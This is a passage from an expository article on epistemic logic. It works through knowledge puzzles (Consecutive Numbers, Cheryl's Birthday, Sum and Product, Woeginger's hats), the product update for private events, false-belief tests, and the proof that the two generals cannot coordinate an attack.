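As *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) points out, Bob's last statement changes nothing, because it is already common knowledge that both know both numbers. No link joins the two chains, so Ann and Bob have common knowledge from the start that her number is even and his is odd. The lower chain matters only to an eavesdropper, who cannot tell (2,3) from (1,2) at the end but knows that one of the numbers is 2.

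Ann's first statement means that her number is not 0. Both of them already knew this, since Bob knew she had 2 or 4. But Ann could not rule out (2,1), and at that world Bob could not have ruled out (0,1). Her statement rules out (0,1), so at (2,1) Bob would now know her number. When he says that he does not, she learns that he has 3. If she had 4, she would still be unable to tell whether he had 3 or 5, so when she says that she knows his number, he learns that she has 2.

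This works without an opening statement because the upper chain ends at (0,1), where Ann would know Bob's number. If the referee could also choose negative numbers, the chains would have no ends. Neither player would know the other's number at any world, and they could keep saying "I don't know" forever without learning anything.

*Knowing-Value Logic with Successor Arithmetic* (Wang 2026) proves in general that if Ann and Bob make n statements of ignorance in turn before one of them claims to know, one of the numbers is n. The usual language cannot state this in a formula, because "Ann does not know Bob's number" would require a separate clause for each of infinitely many numbers. Wang therefore uses Plaza's operator for knowing a value, which is true when the number is the same at every world the agent cannot rule out. He also adds the laws of counting, including that 0 does not come after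 any number.

The players can also learn from each other's mistakes. In a variant from *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, Ann truthfully says that she does not know Bob's number, and Bob then lies and says that he knows hers. Ann wrongly concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. Bob now learns that she has 2, because if she had 4, she would have recognised his lie.

The puzzle goes back to Littlewood's 1953 book. Two players see opposite sides of a card marked with consecutive numbers. The player who sees the higher number wins, but either can veto the round. A player who sees 1 must veto, and by induction someone vetoes every round. Rohit Parikh later devised a version that van Ditmarsch describes as having infinitely many branches of different lengths that meet at one world. No finite number of "I don't know" statements removes all the branches, so the players need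 infinitely many before anyone can know.

### Cheryl's Birthday

Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard a list of ten possible dates for her birthday. She then tells only Albert the month and only Bernard the day, and both know that she has done so. In the table, Albert cannot tell apart dates in the same row, and Bernard cannot tell apart dates in the same column.

| | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
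| May | | 15 May | 16 May | | | 19 May |
| June | | | | 17 June | 18 June | |
| July | 14 July | | 16 July | | | |
| August | 14 August | 15 August | | 17 August | | |

Albert says that he does not know the birthday, but knows that Bernard does not know it either. The first half of this statement rules out none of the dates. Every month has at least two possible dates, so it is already common knowledge that Albert does not know the birthday.

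In the second half of his statement, Albert says he knows that Bernard does not know the birthday. Bernard would know it if it were 19 May or 18 June, because the day numbers 19 and 18 each appear only once. Albert knows only the month, so if it were May or June, he could not be sure that Bernard did not know. His statement therefore deletes all five dates in those months.

Bernard replies that he did not know at first, but now he does. "At first" refers to the original ten dates, when he would not have known on any of the five that remain, so this part of his reply deletes nothing. "Now he does" deletes 14 July and 14 August, which he still could not tell apart, and leaves 16 July, 15 August and 17 August. Albert says that now he knows too, which rules out August, so the birthday is 16 July.

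It matters that Albert *knew* Bernard did not know the birthday. If Cheryl had announced that Bernard did not know, this would have ruled out only 19 May and 18 June. Each remaining day number would have appeared in two months, so Bernard still would not have known the birthday.

Joseph Yeo set the puzzle for a school mathematics olympiad in 2015. It spread worldwide after a Singapore television presenter posted it on Facebook, thinking it was a primary-school problem. *Cheryl's Birthday* (van Ditmarsch, Hartley and colleagues, 2017) reports Yeo's view that the puzzle attracted so much attention because people argued over whether the answer was 16 July or 17 August.

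17 August is the right answer for a different conversation, in which Bernard speaks first. He says that he does not know, which rules out 19 May and 18 June. Albert then says that he does not know either, which rules out 17 June, the only June date left. Bernard can now say that he knows only if the birthday is 17 August, since the days 14, 15 and 16 each still appear in two months.

### Sum and Product

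The order of the statements also matters in a small puzzle from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A referee chooses two different whole numbers from 2 to 7. He tells Mr S their sum and Mr L their least common multiple, the smallest number that both numbers divide. S says that he knows L does not know the numbers. L replies that he now knows them, and S says that he does too.

The model has fifteen worlds. L cannot identify the numbers if the multiple is 6, which fits (2,3), (2,6) and (3,6), or 12, which fits (3,4) and (4,6). S knows that L cannot identify them only if every pair with his sum is one of these five. This rules out 7, which could also come from (2,5), 8 from (3,5), 9 from (2,7) and 10 from (3,7). The only sum left is 5, which only (2,3) produces, so S's statement deletes every other world.

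At (2,3), "L knows the numbers" is false before S speaks and true afterwards. The original model has no world where all three statements are true. L also could not speak first, because his claim to know would delete the five worlds where he does not know the numbers, including (2,3), and S's statement would then be false at every remaining world.

The puzzle is a simpler relative of Sum and Product, which Hans Freudenthal published in Dutch in 1969. The numbers x and y satisfy 1 < x < y and x + y ≤ 100, which gives 2,352 worlds. S knows the sum and P knows the product. P says he does not know the numbers, and S replies that he already knew P didn't. P then says he now knows them, and S says he now does too. Later versions often omit P's first statement because S's reply implies it.

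S's reply deletes every pair whose sum is also the sum of a pair that P could have identified from the product alone. For example, it rules out a sum of 28, because 28 = 5 + 23 and no other allowed pair has the product 115. Ten sums remain: 11, 17, 23, 27, 29, 35, 37, 41, 47 and 53. There are 145 pairs with these sums, and P now knows the numbers if just one of those pairs has his product. The table applies this test to the pairs with sum 17.

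| Pair with sum 17 | Product | Another remaining pair with the same product |
|---|---|---|
| (2,15) | 30 | (5,6) |
| (3,14) | 42 | (2,21) |
| (4,13) | 52 | none |
| (5,12) | 60 | (3,20) |
| (6,11) | 66 | (2,33) |
| (7,10) | 70 | (2,35) |
| (8,9) | 72 | (3,24) |

When P says that he knows the numbers, he deletes every pair in the table except (4,13), so S knows them as well. With any other sum, S would not know them. If the sum were 11, for example, the pairs (2,9), (3,8) and (4,7) would all remain. The numbers are therefore 4 and 13.

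*On Program Completion, with an Application to the Sum and Product Puzzle* (2023) keeps track of the order by giving each stage its own definition. A product is "puzzling at time 0" if more than one of the original pairs has that product, and "puzzling at time 1" if more than one of the pairs left after S's statement does. The product 52 is puzzling at time 0, because it is both 2 × 26 and 4 × 13, but not at time 1, because S's statement has ruled out a sum of 28 and therefore the pair 2 and 26.

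### Woeginger's hats

In a riddle that Gerhard Woeginger wrote for an Advent calendar in 2013, Santa Claus puts coloured hats on 126 gnomes. Each gnome sees every hat except his own, and nobody says which colours Santa has used. Santa will ring a bell every five minutes, and any gnome who has worked out his own colour must leave at the next ring. A gnome called Atto objects that the game would be hopeless if all the hats had different colours. Santa replies that he has chosen the colours so that every gnome can work out his own.

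The gnomes can work out their hat colours from this reply alone. If a gnome's hat had a colour that nobody else wore, he could never tell it from some other colour that he could not see. So each colour must appear on at least two hats. A gnome who sees only one crimson hat knows that his own is crimson, and both wearers leave at the first ring. If he sees two crimson hats and their wearers stay at the first ring, he knows that his is crimson too, and all three leave at the second. In general, a group of n + 1 gnomes with the same hat colour leaves at ring n, though it may leave earlier if no other colour remains.

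Woeginger asks at which ring the last gnomes leave. By his account, 61 gnomes leave during the first eight rings, nobody leaves at the next four, and two groups of 14 leave at the thirteenth. Then 37 gnomes remain. He adds that nobody leaves at seven rings in total, so three of those are still to come. The remaining gnomes must be a group of 18 that leaves at ring 17 and a group of 19 that leaves at ring 18.

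The father's statement that at least one child is muddy is true or false whatever the children do next. Santa's statement is about what the gnomes can work out after hearing it, so to find the worlds where it is true, we must already know which worlds it deletes. Van Ditmarsch handles this circularity with a fixed point. For any set X of colour distributions, let f(X) be the set of distributions in X at which every gnome would eventually leave if X were the whole model. Santa's statement should reduce the model to a set X for which f(X) = X.

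Many sets satisfy this equation. One is a set with a single distribution, even one where all the hats differ, because gnomes who can rule out every other distribution know their colours at once. Van Ditmarsch therefore adds two requirements. Santa mentions no particular colour, so X must stay the same if we exchange colours throughout, such as red for blue. And Santa says only that the game has a solution, so X should be the largest set that meets the other conditions. (In the same way, common knowledge is the weakest solution of its own fixed-point equation.)

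With these requirements, X consists of exactly the distributions in which no colour appears just once. If X contained a distribution in which only one gnome wore green, replacing green with a colour that nobody wore would give another distribution in X. The other gnomes would leave at the same rings in both, so he could never tell the two distributions apart. With three gnomes and four colours, X contains only the four distributions in which all three hats match.

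Logicians can usually prove that a largest fixed point exists by showing that enlarging X never removes anything from f(X). Here, enlarging X can remove something from f(X), because an extra world can prevent someone from learning. For instance, the muddy children do not all find out whether they are muddy if the father's statement deletes 000 and 100, but they do if it also deletes 110. Van Ditmarsch therefore has to prove directly that the hats riddle has a largest fixed point.

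### When ignorance teaches nothing

If the agents' ignorance is already common knowledge, stating it deletes no world reachable from the actual one, so they learn nothing about the facts or about each other. To make progress, they then need information from elsewhere, such as the father's statement or Santa's. If their ignorance is not common knowledge, saying "none of us knows" deletes at least one reachable world. In a finite model, this can happen only finitely many times before someone knows or the ignorance becomes common knowledge.

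Abby's Birthday, one of two puzzles by Jonathan Welton that van Ditmarsch and colleagues present, is like Consecutive Numbers but uses days of the week. Abby and Barry each know the day they were born, and they have common knowledge that the two days are adjacent. Since Monday follows Sunday, the fourteen worlds form a ring instead of a chain with an end. Each world has one neighbour that Abby cannot rule out and another that Barry cannot rule out, so neither could learn anything from the other's ignorance.

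The puzzle setter breaks the ring by announcing that Barry was not born on a Monday. This deletes two neighbouring worlds and leaves a chain of twelve. He then asks Abby and Barry in turn whether they know the other's day, and they answer "no" five times, starting with Abby. Each answer deletes the worlds at both ends of the chain. In the two worlds that remain, Abby was born on a Monday and Barry on a Sunday or a Tuesday. The audience has learned Abby's day, but Abby will never learn Barry's by this method. He knows her day in both worlds, so a "yes" from him would delete neither.

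In Welton's other puzzle, A Blind Guess, three players each wear a digit they cannot see. They know the three digits can be arranged to make a three-digit square number. Two players can see the others' digits, but the third is blind. Each player is to call out when they know their own digit, but for a long time nobody does.

If we divide the silence into rounds, three rounds are enough to delete every world except a ring of six. In these worlds the blind player has a 4, and the two sighted players have two different digits chosen from 1, 4 and 8. A player who sees 4 and 8, for example, cannot tell whether her own digit is 1 or 4, since both 841 and 484 are squares. The sighted players' ignorance is now common knowledge between them, and further silence will never help them. But the blind player can call out his digit, since it is 4 in all six worlds.

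## What happens when some agents hear the news and others do not?

Everyone hears the father's statement and the conversations about numbers and birthdays, so we could model each of them by deleting worlds. Private news needs a different method. If Ann looks at the coin while Bob is away, we must add a new world where she has looked and keep the worlds where she has not, because Bob still considers them possible. *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 1999) develops a general method, first presented in 1998. It represents the event itself by a second Kripke model, since agents can be as uncertain about what has just happened as about the facts.

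### Events and the product update

An event model consists of the events that may have just happened, one of which is the actual event. Each agent has links from each event to the events that agent cannot rule out when that event happens. Each event has a precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to be possible. The precondition of "Ann sees heads" is h, and the precondition of "nothing happens" is a formula that is true everywhere.

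The product update combines a Kripke model with an event model to give the model after the event:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) such that the precondition of event e is true at the old world w.
- An agent has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when she has a link from w to v and a link from e to f.
- The basic facts at (w, e) are the same as at w.

The new actual world is the pair consisting of the old actual world and the actual event. Under the second rule, an agent's uncertainty about the world is independent of her uncertainty about the event, except that preconditions exclude some world-event pairs.

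A public announcement of q is an event model with a single event, whose precondition is q and which every agent recognises. The update pairs this event with each world where q is true and keeps the old links between those worlds, so it has the same effect as deleting the worlds where q is false.

### Three ways for Ann to read the coin

The coin lies heads up in the closed box. At first it is common knowledge that neither Ann nor Bob knows which side is up, so the model has two worlds, H and T, which neither agent can tell apart. Ann then opens the box and sees heads.

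In the first version, Bob watches Ann look at the coin but cannot see it himself. There are two events, "Ann sees heads" and "Ann sees tails", which Ann can tell apart and Bob cannot. Only two of the four world-event pairs meet the preconditions: H with "Ann sees heads" and T with "Ann sees tails". Ann no longer has a link between the two worlds, but Bob does. It is now common knowledge that Ann knows which side is up.

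In the second version, Bob is out of the room and knows that Ann may have looked. We add a third event, "Ann does not look", which is possible at both H and T. Bob cannot tell the three events apart. The update gives the four worlds HL, TL, HN and TN from the first coin model, with the same links.

In the third version, Ann looks secretly and Bob is sure that nothing has happened. Two events are enough to model this, "Ann sees heads" and "Ann does not look". Ann can tell them apart, but Bob's only link from either event leads to "Ann does not look". The update gives three worlds.

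| World | Worlds Ann considers possible | Worlds Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| HL (actual) | HL | HN, TN |
| HN | HN, TN | HN, TN |
| TN | HN, TN | HN, TN |

(Including "Ann sees tails" would add TL, but no chain of links leads there from HL.)

Bob now falsely believes that Ann does not know which side is up. As in the earlier story where he was convinced that she would never peek, he has no link from HL to itself. His links are therefore not reflexive and the truth axiom of S5 fails, so K_b has to mean "Bob believes". This failure cannot occur in the first two versions, because if an agent's links form an equivalence relation in both the old model and the event model, they also form one in the new model.

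The law for knowledge after an announcement has a general form that covers private events. If q is the precondition of event e, and [e]r means that r is true after e whenever e can happen, then

[e]K_i r ↔ (q → K_i [f]r for every event f that i cannot rule out when e happens).

When Ann looks secretly, the only such f for Bob is "Ann does not look", which changes nothing, so Bob believes exactly what he believed before.

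Bob can be sure that Ann has not looked without knowing that she hasn't. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, derive an agent's knowledge from his beliefs by treating two worlds as indistinguishable to him exactly when he would have the same beliefs in both. If we put TL back into the third version, Bob has the same beliefs at all four worlds, so he knows no more than he does in the second version, and the two versions differ only in what he believes.

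The same chapter gives a three-card example of half-private news. Ann holds clubs, Bob hearts and Carol spades, and each has seen only their own card. Ann shows Bob her card while Carol watches without seeing its face. All six possible deals remain in the model, but Bob now knows the deal, and Carol knows that he does. If Bob instead asks Ann to whisper the name of a card she does not have, she has two possible answers for each deal, and the model grows to twelve worlds. Bob learns the whole deal if she whispers "not spades" but nothing if she whispers "not hearts", so Carol cannot tell whether he has learned anything.

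### A muddy child who misses the father's statement

Suppose again that Ann and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean, but Bob is asleep when the father says that at least one of them is muddy. Bob wakes up in time for the questions and believes that the father has said nothing.

If Ann and Carol both openly notice that Bob is asleep, the father's announcement that somebody is muddy doesn't change what any of the children know about the mud or about each other's knowledge of it. Ann and Carol can both see Bob's muddy forehead, and each can see that the other sees it, so they already have common knowledge between them that somebody is muddy. The update gives fifteen worlds, seven where the father has spoken and eight where he has not, but the actual world is bisimilar to 110 in the original cube. Ann rightly concludes nothing from Bob's silence, since he would also be silent if she were clean,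 and none of the children ever finds out whether their own forehead is muddy.

Now suppose nobody notices that Bob is asleep, so Ann and Carol believe that everyone has heard the father. Modelling this requires three events: "Bob misses the statement", "everyone hears it" and "nothing is said". When Bob misses the statement, Ann and Carol consider only "everyone hears it" possible, and Bob considers only "nothing is said" possible.

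| Stage | Ann considers possible | Bob considers possible | Carol considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the statement | 110, 010 (all heard) | 110, 100 (nothing said) | 110, 111 (all heard) |
| After the first silence | 110 (all heard) | 110, 100 (nothing said) | 110, 111 (all heard) |
| After only Ann answers | none | none | none |

Ann takes Bob's first silence to mean that he can see mud on her. Her conclusion that she is muddy is true, but only by luck, because Bob would have been silent in any case. At the second question she says she knows. She expected Bob to answer as well, so his silence contradicts what she believes. Carol expected either both of them to answer or neither, and Bob cannot explain how Ann could know anything. Ann's answer and Bob's silence together rule out every world that any of the three considered possible, so by the truth clause for K_i, all three then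 believe everything, including contradictions.

If Bob were the only muddy child, the same mistake would make Ann and Carol each conclude falsely that she was muddy too. Each would reason that if she were clean, Bob would have answered the first question, but he stayed silent.

Baltag and colleagues describe a case where all three children hear the father, but Ann and Bob later tell each other, while Carol sleeps, that they do not know whether they are muddy. Ann and Bob can then work out that they are muddy. When they announce that they know, there are no worlds left that Carol considers possible. Baltag and colleagues acknowledge that a real child would surely suspect cheating or a miscalculation.

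In another version, Carol only pretends to sleep and thinks she may have heard whispering. The event model has four events, because it must represent both her suspicion and the others' belief that she has none. The update turns the seven worlds that remain after the father's statement into 24. Ann and Bob's announcement that they know confirms Carol's suspicion, and she correctly concludes that she is clean. Ann and Bob still believe that she was asleep, so they wrongly expect her to be confused.

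### Letters that arrive late

*Cheating husbands and other stories* (Moses, Dolev and Halpern, 1986) explores what happens when news spreads unevenly, using a variant of the muddy children puzzle. In the town of Mamajorca, every wife knows whether each husband other than her own is unfaithful. A wife who discovers that her own husband is unfaithful must shoot him. If the queen publicly announces that at least one husband is unfaithful, the wives reason as the muddy children do.

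A later queen, Henrietta II, sends each wife a letter instead. Everyone knows that the letters will arrive eventually, but not on which day. Van Ditmarsch translates this into a muddy children puzzle in which the father gives each child an envelope in private, at a time the others do not know. Suppose all the envelopes arrive before the first question. If only Ann is muddy, she reads that somebody is muddy, sees two clean foreheads and answers at once. If Ann and Bob are both muddy, nobody ever answers. After the first silence, Ann cannot conclude that Bob saw mud on her, because he may not have received his envelope yet. The same doubt remains after every later question, because there is no limit on how late an envelope can arrive.

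Both children know that somebody is muddy, and both have read it in the letter. But Ann does not know that Bob knows it, and two muddy children need that knowledge to work out that they are muddy. A deadline would help. If it were common knowledge that all the envelopes would arrive before the third question, Bob would answer by that question if Ann were clean. If he stayed silent at the third question, she would conclude that she was muddy, and both would answer at the fourth.

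Uncertainty about the delay at least prevents mistakes. Suppose the wives of Mamajorca wrongly assume that all the letters arrived at once, when in fact there is only one unfaithful husband and his wife's letter is a day late. She does not know that any husband is unfaithful, so she shoots nobody on the first day. Every other wife knows about him and concludes from his survival that her own husband must also be unfaithful. The next day, the other wives shoot all the innocent husbands in town.

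Under Henrietta IV, some wives disobey and spare husbands they know are unfaithful. The obedient wives can still eventually identify and shoot their own unfaithful husbands if it is common knowledge that at least one wife is obedient. In van Ditmarsch's version with children, an incorrect answer misleads some children more than others. If Ann and Bob are muddy and Ann wrongly claims at the first question to know whether she is muddy, Bob concludes that he is clean. Carol sees two muddy foreheads, so she realises that Ann cannot know yet.

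### Sally and Anne

So far, events have changed only what the agents know or believe. They can also change the facts, if we give each event a *postcondition* that specifies which facts it makes true or false. In another of van Ditmarsch's variations, the father empties a bucket of water over Ann after saying that somebody is muddy. Everyone now knows that she is clean, so she can answer the first question regardless of what she sees. If she and Bob were both muddy before, Bob learns nothing from her answer and never finds out that he is muddy.

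Psychologists use an event that changes the facts to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. The child then has to say where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is the basket, but children under four usually say the box.

Bolander (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, models the story as a series of product updates. His aim is to give artificial agents a way to reason about such cases, and he makes no claim about how children do it. Before Anne moves the marble, there is one world, with the marble in the basket. The next event model has the same form as Ann's secret look at the coin. In the actual event, "Anne moves the marble", the marble leaves the basket and goes into the box. Anne knows that this is happening, but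 Sally's only link from it leads to "nothing happens". The update gives two worlds:

| World | Marble | World Anne considers possible | World Sally considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | box | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | basket | 2 | 2 |

Sally's return adds only the fact that she is in the room, so she still believes that the marble is in the basket.

Bolander then points out a flaw in this solution. If Sally stays in the room and watches, the same event model still gives her a false belief, because her failure to notice is built into it. He therefore makes the links depend on the world where the event happens. Sally has a link from "Anne moves the marble" to itself if she can see Anne, and to "nothing happens" if she cannot. The facts of each world now include who can see whom, and events such as leaving the room change this. The same two-event model works whether Sally stays or goes.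 With n agents, an ordinary event model would need 2^(n−1) + 1 events to do the same.

This also works for a harder test, about a belief about a belief. John puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. He then watches through the window, without Mary noticing, as she moves the chocolate to a box. Where does Mary believe that John believes it is? Three worlds matter in the final model:

| World | Chocolate | John is watching | World John considers possible | World Mary considers possible |
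|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | box | yes | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | box | no | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | drawer | no | 3 | 3 |

From the actual world, Mary's link leads to world 2, and John's link from there leads to world 3, so Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is in the drawer. John knows that it is in the box, and he also knows what Mary wrongly believes about him.

*Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that uses a reasoning system of this kind. Neural networks turn its sensor data into descriptions of events, and the robot passes a range of false-belief tests involving people.

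### When an agent finds out that she was wrong

The Sally-Anne test stops before Sally looks for her marble. If she looked in the basket and found it empty, that event would have the precondition that the marble is not there. The only world she considers possible does not meet this precondition, so the update would leave her with no links, and she would believe every statement. The three children had the same problem when only Ann answered. Seriality on its own may be lost in the product update, because an agent's link can lead to a world where the event she observes could not have happened.

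*Epistemic Logic and Information Update* describes two remedies. One is Steiner's rule that agents reject any information that contradicts their beliefs. This keeps their beliefs consistent, but Sally would still believe that the marble was in the basket even after seeing that it was not.

The other remedy is a plausibility model, which ranks the worlds an agent cannot rule out. The agent believes whatever is true at all the most plausible worlds. If she learns that none of these is actual, she falls back on the most plausible of the rest. In the third coin story, HN and TN are the most plausible worlds for Bob, with HL and TL ranked below them. If he learns that Ann knows which side is up, he discards HN and TN and falls back on HL and TL. He then believes that she has looked, but he still does not know which side she saw.

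The ranking also gives a better account of what Bob believes on a supposition. Without the ranking, he believes both "if Ann knows which side is up, it is heads" and "if Ann knows which side is up, it is tails", because he believes that she does not know. With it, we check the most plausible worlds where Ann does know, HL and TL. The coin is heads in one and tails in the other, so he believes neither conditional.

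Bolander also suggests using plausibility models to revise false beliefs. For Sally, we could rank "nothing happens" as more plausible than "Anne moves the marble to the box". When she finds the basket empty, she would then conclude that the marble is in the box, but only because the model contains no other explanation. A real Sally might suspect that Anne had pocketed the marble. To allow for this, the model's designer would have to add that event and decide how plausible Sally finds it.

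## Why does no number of messages let the two generals attack?

In the coordinated attack problem, unlike with Henrietta II's letters, a message may never arrive. Two generals, Ann and Bob, have camped with their divisions on two hilltops, and the enemy holds the valley between them. They will win if both divisions attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by sending a messenger across the valley. The journey normally takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost in the dark or the enemy may capture him.

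On this night, the messenger gets through every time. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, ask how long the generals will take to coordinate an attack, and answer that they never can, however many messages arrive.

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem in 1975, in a paper on computer networks, with gangsters instead of generals. The generals come from Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*. They stand for computers that share a database. If one computer records a payment, the other must record it too, but the messages between them may get lost. Yemini and Cohen proved in detail in 1979 that the problem has no solution. They complained that such proofs were cumbersome without formal tools for reasoning about protocols, the rules that tell each party what to send and do. Halpern and Moses offered the logic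 of knowledge as such a tool. According to Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, the two generals problem was the first in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

### A chain of worlds

Suppose Ann decides to attack at dawn and sends Bob a message saying so. If it arrives, Bob sends back an acknowledgement. If that arrives, Ann acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until a message gets lost. We number the worlds by how many messages arrive. At world 0 the first message gets lost, at world 1 the first arrives and the second gets lost, and so on. We also need a world N, where Ann has no plan and sends nothing.

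At worlds 0 and 1, Ann has sent one message and received none, so she cannot tell them apart. At worlds 1 and 2, Bob has received one message and replied to it, and he does not know whether his reply arrived. At worlds N and 0, he has heard nothing. The worlds therefore form a chain:

N –Bob– 0 –Ann– 1 –Bob– 2 –Ann– 3 –Bob– 4 …

(To build the chain by product updates, we can use three events for each message: it arrives, it gets lost, or nobody sends it. The sender cannot tell the first two apart, and the other general cannot tell the last two apart.)

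Let p be "Ann wants to attack at dawn", which is true everywhere except at N.

| World | Ann cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out | True | Still false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | N, 0 | K_a p | K_b p |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | K_b p | K_a K_b p |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | K_a K_b p | K_b K_a K_b p |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | K_b K_a K_b p | K_a K_b K_a K_b p |

After one delivery, Bob knows the plan, but Ann does not know that he does, because she cannot rule out world 0, where he has heard nothing. After two deliveries, Ann has his acknowledgement and knows that he knows the plan. But Bob cannot rule out world 1, where she is still waiting for it. After three, he knows that she knows that he knows, but Ann cannot tell whether her last message arrived.

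World n is n + 1 steps from N, so E^n p is true at world n and E^(n+1) p is false. Each delivery adds one level of "everyone knows", but N remains reachable from every world, so it never becomes common knowledge that Ann wants to attack.

The chain has the same shape as the ones in Consecutive Numbers, where each public "I don't know" deletes a world at the end. Only the receiver can be sure that a message was delivered, so each delivery puts the actual world one step further from the end without deleting any worlds.

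The generals therefore cannot attack at any world on the chain. They can act only on what they have seen, so each must do the same thing at any two worlds he or she cannot tell apart. Nobody attacks at N, and Bob cannot tell N from 0, so he does not attack at 0. Ann must not attack alone, so she does not attack at 0 either, and therefore not at 1, which she cannot tell from 0. Bob then must not attack at 1, and therefore not at 2, which he cannot tell from 1. The same reasoning continues along the whole chain.

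Halpern and Moses first give this argument without worlds, as an induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack. With no messages, Bob does not know of any plan, so they cannot attack together. Now suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must attack even if the last message does not arrive. That message was therefore unnecessary and k messages were enough, which is a contradiction. Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, describes the same proof as repeatedly deleting the last message of a protocol until no messages remain.

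### Runs and local states

The chain describes what the generals know once the messages have stopped, and it covers only one way of exchanging messages. To prove that no protocol works, we need a model of everything that could happen over time under any protocol.

A *run* is one complete history of a system. A run r and a time t make a *point* (r, t). At each point, every agent has a *local state*, which contains all the information the agent has. For a general, this could be what she knew at the start, the messages she has sent and received, and the time on her clock at each one. In Fagin and colleagues' account, the environment also has a state, which covers everything else that matters, such as where the messenger is.

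The points are the worlds of a Kripke model. Two points are linked for an agent exactly when her local state is the same at both. The facts at a point depend on the states of the agents and the environment. Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so the agents' knowledge obeys S5.

The generals' system has one run for each world of the chain. Suppose Ann sends her message at midnight, both generals have accurate clocks, and each replies as soon as a message arrives. In run 3, messages arrive at one, two and three o'clock, and the fourth is lost. The table shows this run through the night.

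| Time in run 3 | Runs Ann cannot rule out | Runs Bob cannot rule out | Newly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:30 | 0, 1, 2 … | N, 0, 1, 2 … | K_a p |
| 01:30 | 0, 1, 2 … | 1, 2, 3 … | K_b p |
| 02:30 | 2, 3, 4 … | 1, 2, 3 … | K_a K_b p |
| 03:30 | 2, 3, 4 … | 3, 4, 5 … | K_b K_a K_b p |

The model already contains every run at every time, so we did not have to delete any worlds or update it. The generals' knowledge changes because their local states change. If Bob had no clock, his links would also connect points at different times.

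Any assumption about the messengers is an assumption about which runs are possible. If messengers never got lost and always took exactly an hour, the system would contain only two runs, N and the one in which every message arrives. From one o'clock on, both generals could tell the two runs apart, and Ann's plan would be common knowledge after a single message.

Programmers often describe machines as knowing things. They might say that once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the data have arrived and can delete its copy. On this definition, the remark means that at every point where the sender has that local state, the data have arrived, and it doesn't require the sender to work anything out.

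The modeller chooses what an agent's local state contains. If it contains her complete history, she never forgets anything. If it contains only what a machine currently has in memory, two different histories can lead to the same state, and the machine can lose knowledge. Halpern and Moses recommend using complete histories to prove that a task is impossible, since agents who cannot do it with everything they have observed cannot do it with less information.

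### Attacking together requires common knowledge

Halpern and Moses use this model to prove two theorems. The first is that whenever generals following a correct, deterministic protocol attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. A protocol is deterministic if each general's local state completely determines what that general does, and correct if neither general ever attacks unless the other attacks at the same time.

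To prove it, let q be "both generals are attacking", and suppose q is true at some point. At any other point where Ann has the same local state, she also attacks, because the protocol is deterministic. Bob attacks there with her, because the protocol is correct, so q is true there too. Hence q is true at every point that Ann cannot rule out, which means she knows q. The same reasoning applies to Bob. So q implies E q throughout the system, and by the Induction Rule q implies C q.

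This proof does not depend on how the generals communicate, so the theorem would hold even if they had a perfect telephone line. Only the second theorem involves the messengers.

### What unreliable messages cannot do

Halpern and Moses say that communication in a system is *not guaranteed* if it meets two conditions:

- At any time, it is possible that no message will arrive from then on.
- If an agent receives nothing during some period, she cannot rule out that nobody else received anything during that period either.

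They prove that in such a system a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge then had no message arrived. More exactly, let r be any run, and let r⁻ be a run with the same starting conditions and clock readings in which no message arrives before time t. Then for every formula s, C s is true at (r, t) exactly when it is true at (r⁻, t).

The proof uses the fact that if Ann has the same local state at two points, then C s is true at both or at neither. She has a link between them in each direction, so any point reachable from one is reachable from the other.

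If no messages arrive before t in run r, each general has the same local state at (r, t) and (r⁻, t), so by the observation C s has the same truth value at both points. Otherwise, suppose the last message to arrive before t reaches Bob. Ann receives nothing between then and t. By the second condition, there is a run r′ that is the same as r until just before this message arrives, in which Bob receives no messages from then until t and Ann has the same local state at t as in r. By the observation, C s has the same truth value at (r, t) and (r′, t). If the last message reaches Ann instead, we exchange the names. Each such step removes at least one message, so after finitely many steps we reach a run in which none arrive before t. On the chain of worlds, this is the walk from world n down to world 0.

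The two theorems together rule out an attack. The generals have no plan at the start, so if no message arrives, neither attacks. In a run without messages, it therefore cannot be common knowledge that they are attacking, since it is false. By the second theorem, it is not common knowledge in any other run either. By the first theorem, they can attack only if it is common knowledge that they are attacking, so under any correct protocol they never attack.

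Some things can still become common knowledge in such a system. If the generals share a clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, with or without messengers. If they had agreed before parting to attack at dawn whatever happened, they could do so without sending any messages. Aspnes mentions this exception, in which the outcome is fixed in advance. The generals in the story have no such agreement, and messengers who may get lost cannot replace it.

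Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can guarantee even the weaker requirement that if one general attacks, the other will attack eventually. According to *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (2021), the problem also remains unsolvable with slightly more reliable messengers, where any message can still get lost and we rule out only the case in which every message is lost for ever. The second theorem also holds for messages that are certain to arrive but may take arbitrarily long, because its induction uses only the second condition.

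### Why a finite level was enough for the children

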